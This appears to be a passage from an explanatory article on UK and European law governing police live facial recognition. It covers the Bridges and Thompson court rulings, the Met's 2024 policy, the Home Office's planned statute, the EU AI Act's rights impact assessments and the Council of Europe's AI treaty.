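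The court found this insufficient because nobody knew the sex or ethnicity of everyone the cameras had scanned. An invented example shows why that matters. About 205 of the 208 false alerts concerned white people, and three concerned others. Suppose the cameras had scanned 100,000 people:

| People scanned who were not white | False alerts per 1,000 white people | False alerts per 1,000 others |
|---|---|---|
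| 1,000 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 5,000 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

The same 208 alerts could therefore mean that the software was worse for ethnic minorities or much better for them. The police couldn't work out which, because the system deleted the data of people who didn't match, and that deletion was an important privacy protection. They would have needed a separate test with volunteers whose characteristics they knew.

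The manufacturer told the court that it had trained the software on a wide mix of faces, but refused to release the details because they were commercially sensitive. The judges found the refusal understandable but held that it didn't relieve the police of a duty they could not delegate. So if a supplier won't disclose enough for a public body to check an AI product for bias, the public body has to test the product itself, have someone else test it, or choose another supplier.

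### The impact assessment and the argument Bridges lost

Data protection law required the police to assess the risks to people's rights and how they would reduce them. The force had written an assessment that acknowledged the effect on privacy and explained that the cameras would capture large numbers of people, so the court thought some of the criticism of it was unfair. But the police had wrongly assumed that the system complied with Article 8, and so failed to properly assess the risks from their own broad discretion or plan how to deal with them. A force can therefore complete every section of an assessment and still break the law if its main legal assumption is wrong.

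Bridges lost on a fourth ground, which concerned a separate data protection document, and on proportionality. The system had already failed the first step, so the court didn't need to consider proportionality, but it did. Bridges argued that the High Court should have weighed the effect on everybody the cameras scanned, as well as on him. The judges replied that the effect on each person was negligible, and that adding up many negligible effects didn't make them weighty.

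This reasoning is convincing for the inconvenience of having one's face scanned and forgotten, but less so for the effect on a protest. If cameras at the entrance discourage one person in twenty from attending, the other nineteen have lost little privacy, but the protest is smaller and the police may have affected politics. Bridges had dropped his claim about freedom of expression and assembly, so the court didn't rule on this kind of harm. The court also left open whether, in a challenge to a general policy, it might be right to consider everyone the policy affects.

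The court's only remedy was a declaration that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully, and both sides agreed that no other was necessary. The court imposed no fine or permanent ban, and the force could use facial recognition lawfully once it had corrected its policy and its assessments.

### The Met's new rules

Police forces rewrote their policies after the ruling. In March 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, issued national guidance on watchlists and camera locations. The National Physical Laboratory then tested the software that the Met and South Wales Police used. In 2023 it reported no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6. At lower thresholds, it found more false matches for Black people. An officer who lowers the threshold to catch more suspects may therefore make the system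 less fair.

The Met adopted its current policy on 11 September 2024. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), it allows live facial recognition in only three situations:

- at crime hotspots, or places where missing people are likely to be
- to protect major events and critical infrastructure
- where specific intelligence indicates that a person the police are looking for is likely to be at a particular place

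The policy also sets criteria for who can be on a watchlist. Before each deployment, the Met must assess in writing whether the deployment is proportionate, including whether it might discourage people from protesting, and a senior officer must authorise it.

Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged this policy. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the Met's system had matched Thompson to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him and asked him to prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. Mistaken matches between close relatives are especially hard for an officer to catch, because the pictures really do look alike. But the claim concerned only the new policy, which the Met adopted almost seven months after the stop.

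The claimants accepted that the police could use the technology in principle. But they argued that the three situations left officers too free to choose where to use it, particularly because hotspots include the "access routes" to them, as Computer Weekly reported. Martin Utley, a professor at University College London, had analysed how much of the city the policy covers, and the claimants used his work to argue that the limits meant little in practice.

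In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed the claim, holding that the policy resolved the questions South Wales Police had left open. The policy let the Met identify hotspots partly by "operational experience", which the claimants called vague. The judges took the phrase to mean the organisation's evidence and experience, used alongside crime data, and not an individual officer's hunch. They refused to admit Utley's reports because the policy's geographical reach didn't determine whether it was lawful.

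The first step of the Article 8 test is therefore limited. A policy can pass it while letting the police scan a large part of London, provided that clear criteria determine which part. The claimants didn't raise proportionality, which concerns whether the police should scan that much, and they brought no claim under the equality duty. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The judges stressed that they weren't deciding whether facial recognition is a good way to police.

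A sound argument supports the court's approach. Crime moves, so a fixed list of streets would soon be out of date, and the public would expect the police to use their knowledge of where crime happens. The risk is that the police, who wrote the criteria and apply them, can also widen them. Another court could review a new version, but only if somebody has the money and evidence to bring a case.

The claimants planned to challenge the ruling, according to *Met Police win landmark court case over use of live facial recognition* (O'Brien, 2026). No outcome appears to have been reported by early December.

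Meanwhile, the Met has been expanding its use of the cameras. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, it mounted them on lampposts and other street furniture instead of on vans. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. The Met planned to install similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

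### Plans for a statute

Parliament has never passed a law specifically about police facial recognition. Big Brother Watch's *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) complains that the technology has spread through police forces and private companies without one. The Home Office began consulting on such a law on 4 December 2025, when it opened its *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025). The *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supported responsible police use of the technology but insisted that data protection law remain central.

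The government had promised to reply within 12 weeks of the consultation's end in February. It replied on 4 November, about six months late. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced a single oversight body to replace several existing roles and a statute that would give the police specific powers and obligations. The new body could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Under the arrangements the Court of Appeal considered in 2020, the camera commissioner could encourage forces to follow the national code but could not enforce it. The new body could seek an injunction without waiting for someone like Bridges to find a lawyer and spend nearly two years in court.

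The government also plans to require rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. This would make much of the equality ruling an explicit requirement, but someone would still have to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

The planned limit on location is weaker than it looks. The Home Office says in its press release that the police would use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". In a city of nine million, wanted people could be present on almost any busy street. In 2020, the Court of Appeal gave a stricter example, a reasonable belief that people on the watchlist *would* be at the location. The final statute may be stricter than the press release, but if it adopts this wording, it will restrict the police less than the third situation in the Met's own policy, which requires specific intelligence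 about a person.

The government points to Croydon, where the Met reported that crime fell by 10.5% from the previous year. This comparison can't show how much of the fall the cameras caused, because other things may have changed too. A better test would compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras. It would also help a court judge proportionality by showing what the public gains from scanning hundreds of thousands of faces.

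William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the government's plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but noted that it doesn't yet specify how to measure necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable, or whether the new body will have enough money. He has watched recent deployments and found that practice differs between police forces. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to put the details before Parliament in its Police Reform Bill.

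### The EU's assessment before use

Bridges got a ruling more than two years after the police first scanned his face. Impact assessments are meant to find problems like those in his case before anyone uses the system. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The requirement covers most high-risk uses listed in Annex III, but not critical infrastructure. It is due to apply from December 2027, along with the other duties for those uses.

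Take a city council that wants to use AI to decide which applications for housing benefit its staff should investigate. Before first using the system, it must describe:

- how the system fits into the council's work
- how long and how often the council will use it
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific harms those people may suffer, such as a long wait for money they need for rent
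- how people will oversee the system
- what the council will do if the harms occur, including how applicants can complain

The list is close to what a court would want to know. The third item resembles the "who" question in the Bridges case, and the fourth should lead the council to ask whether the system flags some groups more than others. But Article 27 doesn't expressly require the council to show that the system is necessary or that a less intrusive option wouldn't be enough, so a council could describe its plans accurately under all six headings without explaining why it needs AI.

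The council sends its results to the market surveillance authority on a template. The Act requires the Commission's AI Office to write this template as a questionnaire, so that organisations can comply "in a simplified manner". A standard form makes it easier for an authority to compare hundreds of assessments and for small councils to complete one, but also easier to copy last year's answers. In similar cases, the council may reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the system's provider, but must update it when something relevant changes.

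Nobody has to approve the assessment. The authority receives it but doesn't have to reply, and the council may start using the system even if its answers describe serious risks. The authority could use its general powers to restrict a dangerous system, and an applicant's lawyer could use the document as evidence that the council knew of the danger. Article 27 isn't on the Act's list of high-risk duties that carry fines, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law. Data protection law is stricter. An organisation that finds a high risk it can't reduce must consult the regulator before processing the data, and the regulator can forbid the processing.

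Public bodies must publish a summary of their findings in an EU database, but police forces don't have to, so the public will probably learn more about a council's benefits software than about a police force's cameras.

The Act has tougher rules for live facial recognition by police in public places. It permits this only for certain purposes, such as finding missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life, or locating suspects in listed serious crimes, and only in countries that have passed a law allowing it. The police must complete the fundamental rights assessment, and a court or an independent authority must authorise each use as necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, police can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. A general watchlist of people wanted on warrants, like the one in Cardiff, wouldn't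 qualify. These rules don't bind British police, because Britain has left the EU.

### The Council of Europe's treaty and HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, has a separate treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the United States and the EU were among the first to sign. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council of Europe members, and binds only those that ratify it.

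The treaty requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state can either apply the treaty's obligations or address the risks by other means. The treaty excludes national defence, so it wouldn't cover Google's or OpenAI's work for the Pentagon even if the United States ratified it.

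The Council of Europe's AI committee adopted HUDERIA, a method for these assessments, in November 2024. A team first studies the system and where it will operate, and considers whether AI is a suitable solution. It then consults the people the system may affect, and rates each possible harm by severity and likelihood, as the OECD advises companies to do. Finally, it plans how to avoid or reduce the harms and remedy any that remain, and repeats the process when circumstances change.

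HUDERIA is more demanding than Article 27 for the team that uses it. If South Wales Police had followed it, the first stage should have led the force to question whether it needed to scan everyone on a shopping street to find a few wanted people. Consultation would probably have identified the risk of racial bias before the lawsuit did. But HUDERIA is guidance that nobody has to use, and states can adopt all of it, part of it or another method. It also doesn't create a regulator to read the results.

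Each country's law therefore determines whether a bad result stops deployment. The treaty requires states to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but leaves the decision to them. States report on their progress to a conference of the treaty's members, which can discuss a weak law but can't strike it down. The treaty also has no court that hears complaints from individuals, so if police stopped a man because facial recognition wrongly matched him to his brother, he would still have to rely on Article 8.
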